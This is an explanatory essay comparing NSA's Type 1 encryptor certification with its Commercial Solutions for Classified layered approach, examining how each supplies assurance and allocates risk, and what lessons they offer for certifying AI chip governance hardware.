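# NSA Type 1 Certification and Commercial Solutions for Classified as Models for Certifying AI Chip Governance Hardware

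## Two ways to approve encryption, and why AI chip policy is interested

The US National Security Agency (NSA) approves encryption for the American government's classified data in two ways. The older way is to certify a single purpose-built device, known as a Type 1 product. Since about 2012, NSA has also approved published designs in which two commercial products encrypt the same data, one after the other, under a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC). Both programmes exist because the people who depend on an encryptor cannot tell from using it whether it is secure. Governments that want hardware to monitor or limit the use of AI chips would face much the same difficulty, so the two programmes are worth studying as models.

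### What an encryptor does, and why its buyer cannot check it

An inline encryptor is a box on the line between an organisation's own network and the outside world. It encrypts outgoing data with a secret key, and a matching box at the far end decrypts the data with the right key. Someone who taps the line in between can't read the data without the key, so classified traffic can cross networks that the government neither owns nor guards. This had become a pressing need by 2007, when the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive systems, observed in *National Policy Governing the Use of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE)* (2007) that users of those systems were starting to send traffic over commercial and foreign public networks. Other encryptors protect stored data, such as the data on a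 laptop that someone might steal.

The law defines a national security system as one that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for cryptologic work related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The term also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine ones such as payroll, and any system that must protect classified information at all times. The rules on buying security products therefore also apply to some systems that hold no classified data.

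An encryptor can appear to work normally while failing to protect its traffic. If its random-number generator is poor, an attacker may need to try only a few million keys to find the right one, yet messages still arrive and decrypt correctly, and the encrypted traffic still looks like noise. Users would also notice nothing wrong if the device leaked readable data through faint radio signals (the government calls the study of such leaks TEMPEST), or if someone at the factory had planted a backdoor that opens only to a particular sequence of inputs. Unlike the faults of most products, these do not show up in normal use, and an eavesdropper who finds one has every reason to keep it secret.

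Testing by the buyer does not help much either. A test can confirm that the box encrypts and decrypts correctly, but the buyer also needs to know that it does nothing else, and no set of ordinary inputs can establish that. The buyer needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a product does what is claimed of it and nothing harmful. The official glossary, CNSS (2015), defines assurance as the "grounds for confidence" that security controls are effective. To provide those grounds, someone with the necessary skill and access has to examine the product, and everyone else has to have a reason to believe the result.

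### Evaluating, certifying and authorizing

Evaluating a product, certifying it, and authorizing a system that contains it are separate acts, though people often confuse them. Different bodies perform them to answer different questions.

Evaluation is the technical examination. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025), by the Pentagon's internal auditor, describes how private laboratories evaluate commercial products sold to the US government. The maker picks one of nine accredited laboratories. The laboratory checks the product against a protection profile, a public set of security requirements and tests for one class of product, such as network devices, operating systems or virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry private traffic through an encrypted tunnel. The laboratory also searches public records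 for known vulnerabilities and tests the product for them. Groups of officials, manufacturers, laboratories and academics write the profiles, so a maker knows before it starts what the product will have to pass.

The method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. As of July 2025, 35 nations had agreed to recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. A maker can often put a product through one evaluation and sell it in all 35, a benefit that NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) advertises to industry.

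The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US body that oversees these evaluations, handles the second step, certification. Its officials review the laboratory's report, and if they find it accurate and complete, they issue a certificate and add the product to a public list. NIAP began as a partnership between NSA and the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but NIST withdrew in 2007 and NSA has run it alone since. NSA is therefore responsible for certifying both commercial and Type 1 products, though it is less directly involved with the commercial ones.

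A certificate covers only the features the laboratory tested, as they were on the date of testing. The maker and the laboratory choose which features to submit, so a device that works as both a network device and a VPN may be certified for only one of those uses. In February 2024 NIAP certified two Ivanti products, a VPN and a system that admits only authorized users and devices to a network, six weeks after Ivanti had begun to disclose serious flaws in them. NIAP officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they had not known of the most recent flaw. The auditors worried about the agencies that buy from NIAP's list. Agencies rely on the list because they cannot repeat the laboratory's tests, so an error in it can lead them to install a vulnerable product on their networks.

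Authorization is a management decision. The authorizing official, a senior person in the agency that will use the equipment, makes it, rather than the laboratory or NIAP. The official looks at the whole system and decides whether it may operate, and in doing so accepts whatever risk remains. (Older documents call this "accreditation.") Two agencies could buy the same certified gateway and reach opposite decisions because one has put it in a guarded building with trained administrators and the other has not. When NSTISSC, the committee that later became CNSS, set out its policy on buying security products, it warned that acquiring the right product was only part of protecting a system, since somebody still had to integrate it properly and submit the result for accreditation.

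The two kinds of approval also apply to different categories of product. A commercial off-the-shelf product is one that a company offers ready-made to the public. CNSS's *NSA-Approved Commercial Solution Guidance* (2012) defines a government off-the-shelf product as one that an agency's technical staff develop, or that an outside firm develops with the agency's money and to its specification. The public cannot buy it, and the government controls its sale and distribution. Type 1 encryptors belong to this government category even when a private company builds them. NIAP does not evaluate government products, according to NSA's CSfC frequently asked questions, so a Type 1 encryptor has no protection-profile certificate and relies on NSA's own examination for its approval.

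### From the Type 1 label to CSfC

NSA took over responsibility for all US government encryption when President Truman created the agency in 1952. For the next half century, it designed or commissioned the government's important cipher machines and kept most of the algorithms secret. In 2003 it approved a published algorithm, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for protecting classified data, but only in products that NSA had also approved. Once the same algorithm could run in a classified encryptor and in an office router, much of the difference between them was in how carefully each was built and checked.

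The April 2010 edition of the CNSS glossary defined four types of cryptographic products. Type 1 products were equipment that NSA had classified or certified for encrypting classified and sensitive national security information, developed through NSA's own processes and containing NSA-approved algorithms. Type 2 products also needed NSA certification, but protected sensitive unclassified information. Type 3 products met ordinary commercial standards and protected sensitive unclassified data; they contained NIST-approved cryptography or had passed a NIAP evaluation. Type 4 products were commercial products that no government body had certified for any official use.

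On that scale, a commercial product with a NIAP certificate stood two steps below a Type 1 encryptor. CSfC assumes that two such products, if they are independent and correctly configured, can do a job that used to require the top grade, because an attacker would have to defeat both. NSA's April 2012 leaflet, *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, gave speed as the motive. Government customers wanted current commercial technology on their classified networks, and NSA promised solutions that they could field in "months, not years". According to the leaflet, NSA would look first to commercial technology but continue to support government-built products where nothing else would do.

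Two months later, in a memorandum dated 6 June 2012, CNSS formally allowed agencies to protect classified information with a layered commercial solution instead of a certified government product, provided that the agency's authorizing official had approved the implementation as following NSA's documentation. Buyers had been asking for "Type 1" because they understood it to mean "approved by NSA", but a CSfC solution could never be a Type 1 product, even with NSA's approval. CNSS therefore introduced the term "NSA-approved commercial solution" in the memorandum and said it would add the term to the next glossary.

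The policy came after the practice. CNSS policies bind every department and agency that operates national security systems, and NSA's role in them dates to a 1990 presidential directive. *CSfC Overview*, a set of briefing slides by Dunker and Green, cites that directive as one of the two sources of the agency's authority in this field. Two of these policies matter here.

CNSS Policy 11 governs the buying of security products. Its predecessor, from January 2000, told agencies to use evaluated products, whether government or commercial. The June 2013 revision made layered solutions, built from two or more evaluated commercial products, the preferred choice for national security systems where they are available and meet an organisation's needs. It also required any commercial security products that agencies buy to comply with NIAP's requirements. NIAP attributes the preference to lower cost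 and earlier delivery, but it has an interest in the commercial route because it oversees the evaluations on which that route depends. CNSS reissued Policy 11 on 28 February 2025. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the new edition still requires agencies to choose commercial products for national security systems from NIAP's list. NSA's guidance still cites the 2013 text for the preference for layered solutions.

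CNSS Policy 7, dated 9 December 2015, governs CSfC and applies to any agency that uses, tests or plans to use a CSfC solution. As NSA summarises the rules, an agency may build only with products from NSA's Components List and must register the finished solution with NSA. The Deputy National Manager for national security systems must approve the design that the solution follows, which NSA calls a capability package. Under the policy, the Deputy National Manager accepts the risk in the published design, the agency's authorizing official must ensure that the fielded equipment matches it, and the head of the agency remains ultimately responsible for protecting the system.

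CNSS dropped the Type 1 label from its official glossary, but suppliers still use it. The 2010 edition marked all four types as candidates for deletion, and CNSS removed them in April 2015. The 2015 glossary repeats the old Type 1 definition almost word for word under "NSA-approved product", leaving out only the closing remark that such products protect the systems with the most stringent needs. NIST's *NSA-approved product* page still carries this definition. The 2015 glossary also has an entry for "NSA-approved commercial solution", as promised in the 2012 memorandum. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023), a set of white papers from a defence electronics company, still devotes a whole instalment to "Type 1". It describes Type 1 as the government off-the-shelf option and warns that much of the information about it is classified.

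NSA uses the label too. The agency now tells customers that its policy makes CSfC the first option to consider, but it also says that CSfC "has not replaced Type 1" and is an alternative to it, with the choice depending on the customer's needs. CSfC covers only the uses for which NSA has published a design, and some customers have requirements that only a government product can meet. Because one agency runs both methods at the same time, for the same class of secrets, they are unusually easy to compare.

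### The question for AI chips

AI chip governance hardware is hardware on or beside an AI chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. One proposed design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would enforce rules that the parties could update. A government might want such a device to confirm that a data centre in another country is keeping to an agreed limit on AI training. It would learn little about whether to trust the device by watching the chip do its everyday work, just as a buyer learns little by watching an encryptor pass traffic, because a device that misreports only under special conditions otherwise looks exactly like one that never does. Somebody therefore has to supply assurance, as with encryptors. This is harder for AI chips, because an agency that buys an encryptor wants it to work and keeps it under guard, while the owner of an AI chip may be trying to defeat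 the device. A foreign government also has little reason to take NSA's word for what American hardware does. Before anyone can rely on such hardware in an agreement, the parties will have to settle who certifies it and how.

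## Type 1: the government certifies one product

In NSA's older method, the agency itself examines and certifies a single device, which must provide all the assurance. The TACLANE-FLEX, designated KG-175F by the government, is a current example. This network encryptor weighs less than five pounds and fits three across in a standard equipment rack. NSA has certified it for information up to Top Secret/SCI. (SCI, or sensitive compartmented information, concerns intelligence sources and methods and has its own access controls.) According to the maker's data sheet, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-FLEX (KG-175F) Encryptor* (2023), it carries between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second in each direction, depending on the plug-in interface and software the customer chooses. Little is public about how NSA certified this device, but the agency's programme descriptions, the official handling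 rules and makers' literature outline the process.

### How NSA chooses what to evaluate

NSA chooses which products, such as encryptors, it will evaluate for Type 1 certification, and it does most of the choosing before it looks closely at their security. *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a web page that the agency last reviewed in April 2012, lists ten steps. (COMSEC is short for communications security.) The company contacts NSA's business office and fills out a questionnaire about its product. If NSA sees a business case, the company sends a detailed proposal, and NSA reviews the technology and its market. NSA then accepts the product and signs a legal agreement with the company. The security evaluation is step nine, and certification is step ten.

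NSA said it screened products this way because it had "limited IA resources" (IA, or information assurance, was the agency's name at the time for defensive work). It wanted its evaluators to work on products that would make good, inexpensive secure communications widely available to the government. A sound encryptor that only a few offices would buy could therefore be refused at step four, and its maker would learn nothing about its security from the refusal. The maker of a commercial product picks a private laboratory to evaluate it and so doesn't have to compete for NSA's evaluators.

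An agency with an unusual need could instead commission a product itself and pay for its development under NSA's *User Partnership Program*. NSA and the agency's programme manager set the security requirements together, then NSA evaluated the product and authorized its use for the intended application.

A company probably needs a government customer whichever route it takes. Curtiss-Wright, which sells storage equipment built around Type 1 encryptors, wrote in 2020 that a new device normally needs a significant "program of record" (an established and funded defence acquisition programme) as its sponsor. The sponsor provides money, and its backing helps to win NSA's support. A government sponsor of this kind paid for the development of the KG-204, a General Dynamics encryptor for stored data, and for a Curtiss-Wright storage unit to go with it. NSA also develops some Type 1 equipment for itself,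 out of its classified budget.

### Requirements, design and examination

The security requirements for a Type 1 device are strict and, according to Curtiss-Wright, classified. A company new to the field can read a protection profile, but its engineers will need security clearances before they can read all the Type 1 requirements.

NSA therefore has to be involved while the company is still designing the product. Under the official definition in NIST's *commercial COMSEC evaluation program (CCEP)*, NSA contributes standards, algorithms, evaluations and guidance, while industry designs, develops and produces the product. Early involvement lets NSA's specialists object to a weak design before the company has built it, when it is still fairly easy to change. The drawback is that the evaluators judge a design they helped to shape. NIAP reviews the report of a commercial laboratory, but NSA's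 published steps include no separate body to review its evaluators' verdict.

Curtiss-Wright names five areas that NSA tests and formally analyses, and says there are others. Cryptographic security concerns the algorithms and keys, so an evaluator should catch a poor random-number generator here. Functional security concerns whether the device carries out its protective functions correctly. For tamper resistance, evaluators must consider what an attacker who has the device could extract or alter. They also check for radio leaks. The FLEX meets TEMPEST Level 1, which the CNSS glossary defines as the highest of the government standard's three levels of containment.

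The fifth area is manufacture and distribution, because someone at the factory could swap a part and defeat even a flawless design. NSA's *Cryptographic Modernization (CryptoMod) Classification Guide* (2010), a leaked document that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2014, shows one way NSA guards against such tampering. During production, NSA classified as Secret the values that a device uses to verify its software, in order to guarantee their integrity, but it saw "no inherent sensitivity" in them once a device contained them. Their integrity probably mattered because a saboteur who substituted other values on the production line could make the device accept other software. The American parameters for signing the software remained Top Secret.

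NSA certifies a product for a particular classification level and particular conditions of use. It certified the KG-204 for Top Secret/SCI, but the older DAR-400E, another storage encryptor from General Dynamics, only for Secret and below. The KG-204 is also approved for unattended operation, which most of the storage encryptors in Curtiss-Wright's survey were not. A design that is secure enough for a guarded room may not be secure enough for a drone that comes down in hostile territory with nobody on board to erase the keys. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, and Curtiss-Wright says a device needs recertifying only if someone discovers a vulnerability.

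### Why NSA accepts a single layer

A Type 1 encryptor has no backup if it turns out to be flawed, whereas a CSfC solution has a second product. It can also fail more dangerously than most network equipment, because a broken encryptor may keep passing traffic without encrypting it, while a broken router usually stops passing traffic. The designers therefore have to assume that parts will fail and make sure the device stops transmitting when they do.

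If a hardware fault causes the encryption circuit to pass its input through unencrypted, a carelessly designed device would send out readable data. A device that checks itself can catch the fault by encrypting a test message and comparing the result with a stored correct answer, or by running the same data through two circuits and comparing the outputs. If the results don't match, the device shuts off its output, which disconnects the users but keeps their data secret.

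Evaluators then have to look for faults that the checks would miss, including faults in the checking circuits. The CNSS glossary defines this work, security fault analysis, as an assessment, usually of hardware, to determine a device's security properties when a fault occurs. The device's layout can help with this analysis. The FLEX has separate sets of connectors for plaintext and ciphertext, so an engineer can trace every path between the two sides and check whether any bypasses the encryption.

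A Type 1 device in effect contains its own redundancy. This should protect well against random breakdowns, because engineers can work out what happens when each part fails. It protects much less against a mistake in the requirements or a design flaw that every reviewer missed, since the self-checks may contain the same mistake. For protection against such errors, users depend on the skill of NSA's evaluators and on their access to the full design. The amount of internal checking NSA requires is not public, so outsiders can't tell which of these techniques the FLEX uses.

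Curtiss-Wright, which sells both Type 1 and CSfC equipment, points out that a single layer may also mean less hardware to fit into a vehicle.

### The TACLANE-FLEX in service

The public record of the FLEX begins with its certification, which General Dynamics (2017) announced that July. The company built it with the same shape and fittings as an older model, the TACLANE-Micro, so that customers could swap one for the other. The announcement quotes Paul Pittelli, NSA's chief of information assurance capabilities, on the device's flexibility and its compatibility with encryptors already in the field. Neither Pittelli nor the company described the tests or named a sponsor.

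A FLEX needs a key before it can protect anything. An operator can load one through a dedicated port, or the FLEX can generate a shared key with another encryptor. The DAR-400E generates its keys internally, while NSA supplies the keys for the KG-204, which are classified. Where NSA supplies the keys, it continues to help protect the data long after certification.

The operator switches the FLEX on with a removable token, the cryptographic ignition key. Removing it leaves the device unusable and unclassified, according to NATO's catalogue entry, *TACLANE FLEX (KG-175F)*. Viasat's *KG-250X* (2025) describes a rival encryptor that works the same way. An operator who fears capture can also erase the device's keys, which the government calls zeroizing, and the FLEX has an input for triggering this remotely.

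A Top Secret encryptor of this kind remains a controlled cryptographic item even without its keys. NIST's *controlled cryptographic item (CCI)* defines this as unclassified equipment that moves through a special material control system, or an equivalent one, so that the government can account for it. The briefing form that the US Department of Defense (DoD) uses for people who handle such items describes a network of accounts, each with a custodian who is personally responsible for everything charged to it. These precautions make sense even when the encryptor holds no keys, because a thief could take it apart to study the design, or alter it and put it back.

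Because these rules are a burden in the field, NSA places some encryptors in a lighter category. CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012, reissued 2019) sets out the terms. A cryptographic high value product contains only unclassified components and algorithms, and agencies may use it for information up to Secret. It needs about the same care as a computer or military radio until a key is loaded, when it needs the same protection as the key. If someone loads a Top Secret key by mistake, the user must erase it at once and file an incident report. An agency that loses a device with a key loaded must tell NSA, but its own security staff handle the loss of a device without a key.

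A customer who chooses General Dynamics' TACLANE-C175N encryptor over its TACLANE-Nano gets the lighter rules but gives up certification for Top Secret. The Nano is a controlled item certified for Top Secret/SCI. NSA has certified the C175N, a variant of the Nano in the high value category, only for Secret and below. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption* recommends the C175N for unmanned vehicles and for missions where troops may have to leave equipment behind. It still counts the C175N as Type 1 because the device went through NSA's development and certification process.

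### Export

Type 1 devices fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on arms exports. Curtiss-Wright tells customers that, subject to review, they may be able to export one to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It warns that a vehicle with a Type 1 encryptor may be impossible to sell even to Japan, France or Germany.

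Official sources suggest somewhat more latitude. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages US arms sales to foreign governments, describes a release process that covers every NATO member, Australia and New Zealand. NATO lists the FLEX as approved for COSMIC TOP SECRET, the alliance's highest classification. Sales to other countries and international organisations are also possible, since DSCA's 2012 *Revised Notes for Communications Security (COMSEC) Enhanced End-Use Monitoring (EEUM)* has separate terms for monitoring communications security equipment they have bought. Curtiss-Wright's warning is probably best read as advice about the commercial risk of counting on a release, not as a statement of what the rules forbid.

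Still, no foreign buyer is entitled to one of these devices. CNSS and NSA approve a transfer only when it brings a clearly defined benefit to American foreign policy, military, intelligence or economic objectives. DSCA rules issued in 2006 also required the buyer to have a bilateral agreement with the United States before receiving such equipment as part of a command or intelligence system. CNSS Policy 8, which governs these releases, is not public, so a prospective buyer can't read the full criteria.

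### Who carries the risk

When NSA certifies an encryptor, it takes responsibility for the judgement that the device is strong enough for a given classification level, provided that people use it as instructed. The 2012 rules make this explicit for high value products by requiring the director of NSA's information assurance work to sign an approval letter, and users to follow the letter's terms and the device's operating doctrine. The agency that buys the encryptor doesn't have to assess the cryptography for itself.

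The agency is still responsible for everything around the encryptor. A system that contains a Type 1 encryptor needs an authorizing official's approval, like any other system. Even if the FLEX does everything NSA certified it to do, it can't protect secret files that an employee copies before they reach it. General Dynamics says in the data sheet's small print that high-assurance encryption is only one portion of a network's defences.

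General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells Type 1 encryptors, invites customers to learn "the risks of using CSfC" in its chart *High Assurance Encryption Secures Your Critical Missions* (2023). The chart calls CSfC a "shared risk model" because the agency's authorizing official is responsible for registering, configuring and maintaining the solution. The label suggests a contrast with Type 1, but NSA and the agency share the risk under both programmes. A Type 1 device does, however, leave the agency fewer security decisions to get wrong, because its encryption arrives already designed and approved as a unit.

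### What outsiders cannot check

The FLEX's NSA certification is public, but people without a clearance cannot find out in any detail why NSA granted it. The requirements are secret, and NSA publishes no evaluation report that would let a reader judge how thoroughly the device met them.

Even the algorithm a device uses may be unclear. The FLEX can run both NSA's classified algorithms, known as Suite A, and public ones. Under the 2010 classification guide, the link between a named certified device and a public algorithm outside Suite B, NSA's approved public set, was Secret, partly because a public algorithm's name could serve as cover for a classified one. The guide also mentions an "Assessment of Type 1 Cryptographic Products", which lists devices with their algorithms and the dates that govern their retirement. NSA classified the full list Top Secret and marked it releasable only to the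 Five Eyes governments.

This secrecy has a reasonable justification. An attacker who read the requirements would learn which dangers NSA had considered and could infer which it might have missed. An attacker with a list of ageing encryptors would know where to attack first. The drawback is that independent experts can't look for errors in the requirements or the designs, as they can with a public protection profile. An American agency may accept this because NSA is protecting the secrets of the government they both serve.

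The most serious gap is the lack of any public record of failures. Users of high value products must report evidence of tampering and the loss of any keyed device to NSA, so the agency presumably knows a good deal about what goes wrong. But it publishes no account of these incidents, of products that failed evaluation, or of flaws found after certification. When NIAP certified two Ivanti products with serious flaws, the flaws were public and auditors could ask how it had happened. A similar mistake with a Type 1 encryptor might never become known outside the government, so the lack of publicly known breaches is only weak evidence that the devices are secure. Curtiss-Wright's *NSA High Assurance Type 1 Encryption* calls Type 1 the US government's "highest standard" for protecting classified information. That may well be true of the examination, but no public failure rate shows how much safer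 it makes the devices.

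## CSfC: the government approves a design made of two products

CSfC is far more open than Type 1 certification. Anyone can read the security requirements for its products, the list of products NSA accepts and most of the rules for combining them. NSA also does less of the work itself. It approves a design, private laboratories test the products, and the agency that needs the encryption builds the system.

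According to Curtiss-Wright's *What is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)?*, the design needs two products so that if one layer of encryption fails, the other should still protect the data. A layer may fail because an administrator misconfigures a product, an operator makes a mistake, or an attacker finds a flaw in the maker's implementation. One layer would be enough for classified data if it used NSA's approved commercial algorithms and everyone implemented it properly.

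An approved solution requires two processes. In one, a company gets its product onto NSA's Components List. In the other, an agency designs a system, choosing its products only from that list, and registers the system with NSA.

### The product track

A company that wants to sell a VPN gateway for CSfC begins with the relevant protection profile. The requirements specific to gateways are in the *PP-Module for VPN Gateways*, an add-on to a more general profile. The module covers devices that connect two or more networks and form one end of a tunnel using IPsec, a standard method of encrypting internet traffic packet by packet. The baseline requirements are for linking several sites, but a product may also accept connections from remote users.

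A protection profile leaves some requirements optional. NIAP will certify a product without them, but NSA requires some of them for CSfC, so a gateway can hold a valid NIAP certificate and still not qualify. NSA's *CSfC Components List* links to the ones it requires for most classes of product. A company that discovered them only after its evaluation would probably have to go back to the laboratory. NSA therefore asks companies to contact it while they are still developing the product and before they sign an evaluation contract.

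The laboratory, which may be American or foreign, then tests the product. NSA won't add the product to its own list until the evaluation is complete and NIAP has put the product on its public list.

Even then, NSA can refuse. The company fills out a questionnaire for each product, and NSA considers the "totality of circumstances", including the company's past willingness to fix vulnerabilities, its supply chain, any foreign ownership or influence, and the product's proposed uses. NSA also considers any other relevant information it has, which could include things it can't discuss. Although most of the process is public, NSA promises only to notify the company of its decision, not to give reasons.

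If NSA is satisfied, it signs a memorandum of agreement with the company. According to NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, the agreement requires the product to have both a NIAP certificate and FIPS certification, a separate government validation of its cryptography. The company also agrees to fix vulnerabilities promptly, which matters because someone will probably find new flaws after the laboratory's tests.

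NSA updates the list every two to three weeks. In mid-2026 it included VPN gateways from Cisco, Juniper, Palo Alto Networks, SonicWall and a few smaller suppliers, but its categories for e-mail clients and web browsers were empty. Approval can cover only part of what a product does. For example, NSA lists Hypori's Halo apps for Android and iOS only for their ability to set up an encrypted connection.

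Open-source software is hard to fit into this process because a volunteer project may have nobody who can pay a laboratory or sign an agreement to supply patches. NSA will list an open-source component if it has a responsible sponsor and an NSA-approved plan for its Common Criteria evaluation. NSA also requires a plan for maintaining the component afterwards, including version updates and patches. An agency that wants to use an open-source component sends NSA both plans and names the parties responsible.

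Open-source code therefore faces the same evaluation as any other product. Outsiders can inspect it for flaws, which is an advantage, but NSA does not accept their inspection in place of laboratory tests. The list does include LUKS, the open-source disk-encryption system for Linux, in a version that NIAP certified in May 2025. The vendor is CACI, a defence contractor, so NSA can hold a company responsible for patches even though the underlying code is free.

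### The solution track

In the solution track, NSA first writes a capability package for each kind of system it is willing to approve. The package contains a reference design and rules for configuring the products, but it doesn't specify vendors. Some rules have both a threshold version, which every solution must meet, and a stricter objective version, which may become the threshold in a later edition. NSA publishes drafts for comment, but agencies can't register a solution against a draft. NSA also tests the security of the packages and puts them through an independent senior review before the Deputy National Manager approves them.

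Each package comes with a classified risk assessment, according to NSA's *Capability Packages*, the web page from which agencies download the designs. Officials with the right clearance can get the assessment over the government's classified networks. The public can read NSA's instructions to agencies but not its full account of the remaining risks, so CSfC keeps some of the secrecy of Type 1.

The package for linking fixed sites is Multi-Site Connectivity, now at version 1.3.0, dated 27 March 2026. The other three main packages, all revised the same month, are Mobile Access for phones and laptops on outside networks, Campus WLAN for Wi-Fi inside an agency's own premises, and Data at Rest for stored data. NSA has also approved a Tactical package for portable battlefield networks but doesn't offer it for public download.

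An agency should contact NSA before it buys equipment or finalises a design. The agency then chooses its products, builds the system and tests it. NSA strongly encourages but does not require agencies to hire a trusted integrator, a company it has vetted for this work.

The vetting mostly concerns how the company runs its business. An integrator must meet at least one recognised standard for laboratories, quality management or process maturity, and show on request that it has suitable staff. At least one team member needs a clearance matching the data the system will handle. The company does not need previous CSfC experience, and NSA usually takes about a month from application to signed agreement. A place on the integrator list is therefore decent evidence that a company is well run, but weaker evidence that it has built secure CSfC systems before. The integrator also cannot approve what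 it builds.

When the system is ready, the agency sends NSA a registration form signed by its authorizing official, along with network diagrams, test results and a checklist showing how the system meets each rule. For a multi-site system, the agency must also explain how it will operate the system, manage its digital certificates and keep working in an emergency. If the documents show that the system complies, NSA sends a letter acknowledging the registration, usually for one year.

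A system that departs from the package needs special permission. A review board and then a technical advisory council consider the deviation before a senior decision-maker at NSA rules on it. NSA warns that deviations discovered late take agencies a long time to resolve and are expensive for NSA.

The certification process, rather than the agency, causes some deviations. In January 2025 NIAP certified a Cisco virtual firewall running on version 7.0 of ESXi, VMware's software for hosting virtual machines. NSA now recommends running the firewall on version 8.0. Because the package requires the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, an agency that follows this advice must ask NSA to approve a deviation.

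### A packet's journey between two sites

The multi-site design dates to NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (August 2012). It puts one encrypted tunnel inside another. NSA calls the protected network, where classified data is readable, the red network. The network between the two encryptors is gray, and the outside network is black.

Suppose an analyst at one site requests a file from a server at another, and both tunnels use IPsec. The request starts on the red network as an ordinary packet, which contains the text of the request and the addresses of the analyst's computer and the server. The inner encryptor encrypts the whole packet, including the addresses, places the result inside a new packet addressed to the inner encryptor at the other site, and sends the new packet onto the gray network.

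The gray network may be just a few cables and boxes in the same building. It carries the packet to the outer encryptor, which encrypts everything again, including the address of the far inner encryptor, with a different key. The outer encryptor then adds the address of its counterpart at the other site and sends the packet onto the black network. If the black network is the public internet, NSA's briefing slides call for a firewall between it and the outer encryptor at each site.

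At the far site, the outer encryptor removes the outer layer of encryption and passes the packet onto the gray network there. The inner encryptor removes the remaining layer and delivers the original request to the server over the red network. The server's reply takes the same path in reverse. Neither the analyst's computer nor the server has to be configured for the tunnels.

Either tunnel can use MACsec instead of IPsec. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, the units in which data travels across a local link. An agency can also use the same physical equipment for red networks at different classification levels, but the design connects only networks at the same level to each other.

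The encryptors use digital certificates to prove their identity to each other before they set up a tunnel. For data up to Top Secret, NSA requires AES with 256-bit keys for encryption, and RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic-curve cryptography for checking identities and agreeing on keys. A large quantum computer could break all three of these public-key methods, which would expose both tunnels. The March 2026 edition of NSA's key-management rules therefore adds quantum-resistant algorithms as an objective, which means agencies don't yet have to use them. An agency that needs protection sooner, perhaps because its intelligence must stay secret for decades, can load secret keys into the encryptors in advance under a separate set of rules.

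### What an attacker gains by breaking one layer

An attacker who taps the public network without breaking either layer sees packets travelling between two outer encryptors. The attacker can't read the contents but can count the packets and see when the sites are busy.

Suppose the outer encryptor has a poor random-number generator, and the attacker works out its key. Each packet the attacker decrypts contains another encrypted packet. The attacker learns the addresses of the inner encryptors and can study traffic patterns between them. The analyst's request and the addresses of the analyst's computer and the server remain hidden.

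The agency is in more danger if the attacker takes control of the outer encryptor, because the attacker can then send packets directly to the inner encryptor and look for a flaw in that too. But the gray network is a good place to catch an intruder because its normal traffic is predictable. Apart from administrators' messages for managing the equipment, it should carry only encrypted packets between known inner encryptors, so any other traffic a sensor detects there is a reason to investigate. NSA's rules on continuous monitoring cover multi-site systems.

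If the inner encryptor fails, or even stops encrypting altogether, but the outer one holds, an eavesdropper on the public network learns nothing new. A CSfC solution can therefore survive the kind of fault that a Type 1 device needs elaborate self-checks to guard against. However, a technician with access to the gray network could then read everything that passed through it, so the agency has to guard the gray equipment as well.

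The outer encryptor is less effective against a sabotaged inner encryptor. The inner encryptor handles readable data, so in principle it could signal secrets to an eavesdropper by varying the timing or size of its packets. The outer encryptor would scramble the contents but might leave much of the pattern of timing and sizes intact.

An attacker has to defeat both layers to read the traffic directly from the public network, but not necessarily at the same time. Someone who records the packets today can break the outer layer next year and the inner layer several years later. How much harder it is to break both layers than one good encryptor depends on whether a single flaw could affect both products.

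### Who answers for what

Under CSfC, the Deputy National Manager accepts the risk in the published design. If two correctly configured tunnels leaked data because NSA had arranged them badly, the mistake would be NSA's. The agency's authorizing official is responsible for making sure that the system complies with the design and stays compliant after the agency installs it.

The authorizing official takes on this responsibility by signing the registration form. In signing, the official either asserts that the system follows the package or acknowledges a deviation that NSA has approved, and in both cases accepts the risk of putting the system into use.

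Some packages leave difficult decisions to the authorizing official. A laptop built to the Data at Rest package keeps its data confidential when switched off, but the design can't guarantee that nobody tampered with it while it was out of its user's control. The official has to define when such a laptop counts as "lost". If the definition is too narrow, an employee might leave the laptop in a hotel room, recover it an hour later and unlock it without knowing that someone had altered it.

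Responsibility for a hidden flaw in a listed product is less clear. The laboratory tested the product, NIAP certified it, NSA listed it and the agency chose it. The agency must also assess the supply chain of every component it uses. The design is meant to withstand the failure of one product, so an unknown flaw in one layer is presumably part of the risk that the Deputy National Manager accepts. Once the flaw is public and a patch is available, responsibility shifts towards the agency, which installs patches under its own local policy. NSA can help by sending risk notifications and advice on reducing the risk.

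NSA checks compliance mainly by reviewing the checklist, diagrams and test results. Its published registration steps include no inspection of the installed equipment, so NSA may never find out if an administrator misconfigures a gateway and the customer agency's tests miss the error.

Responsibility becomes harder to divide when several systems share equipment. NSA already lets one authorizing official run multi-site, mobile and Wi-Fi solutions over a single gray network, which saves money. It has also outlined a "Global Gray" network that a body such as the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, might provide as a service. Several authorizing officials would then each be responsible for part of the system, and a failure in the shared part could affect them all.

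### Exchanging data with foreign partners

Agencies can use CSfC to protect classified data that they exchange with foreign partners, but only if the United States owns and operates every component of the solution, including the encryptors at the partner's end. An American authority also issues the certificates that the encryptors use to identify each other.

NSA says it is exploring letting each country own and operate the equipment on its own side. It is also considering whether each could issue its own certificates. Either change would mean relying on a foreign government to configure, guard and patch half of the system, while an American authorizing official would still sign for compliance.

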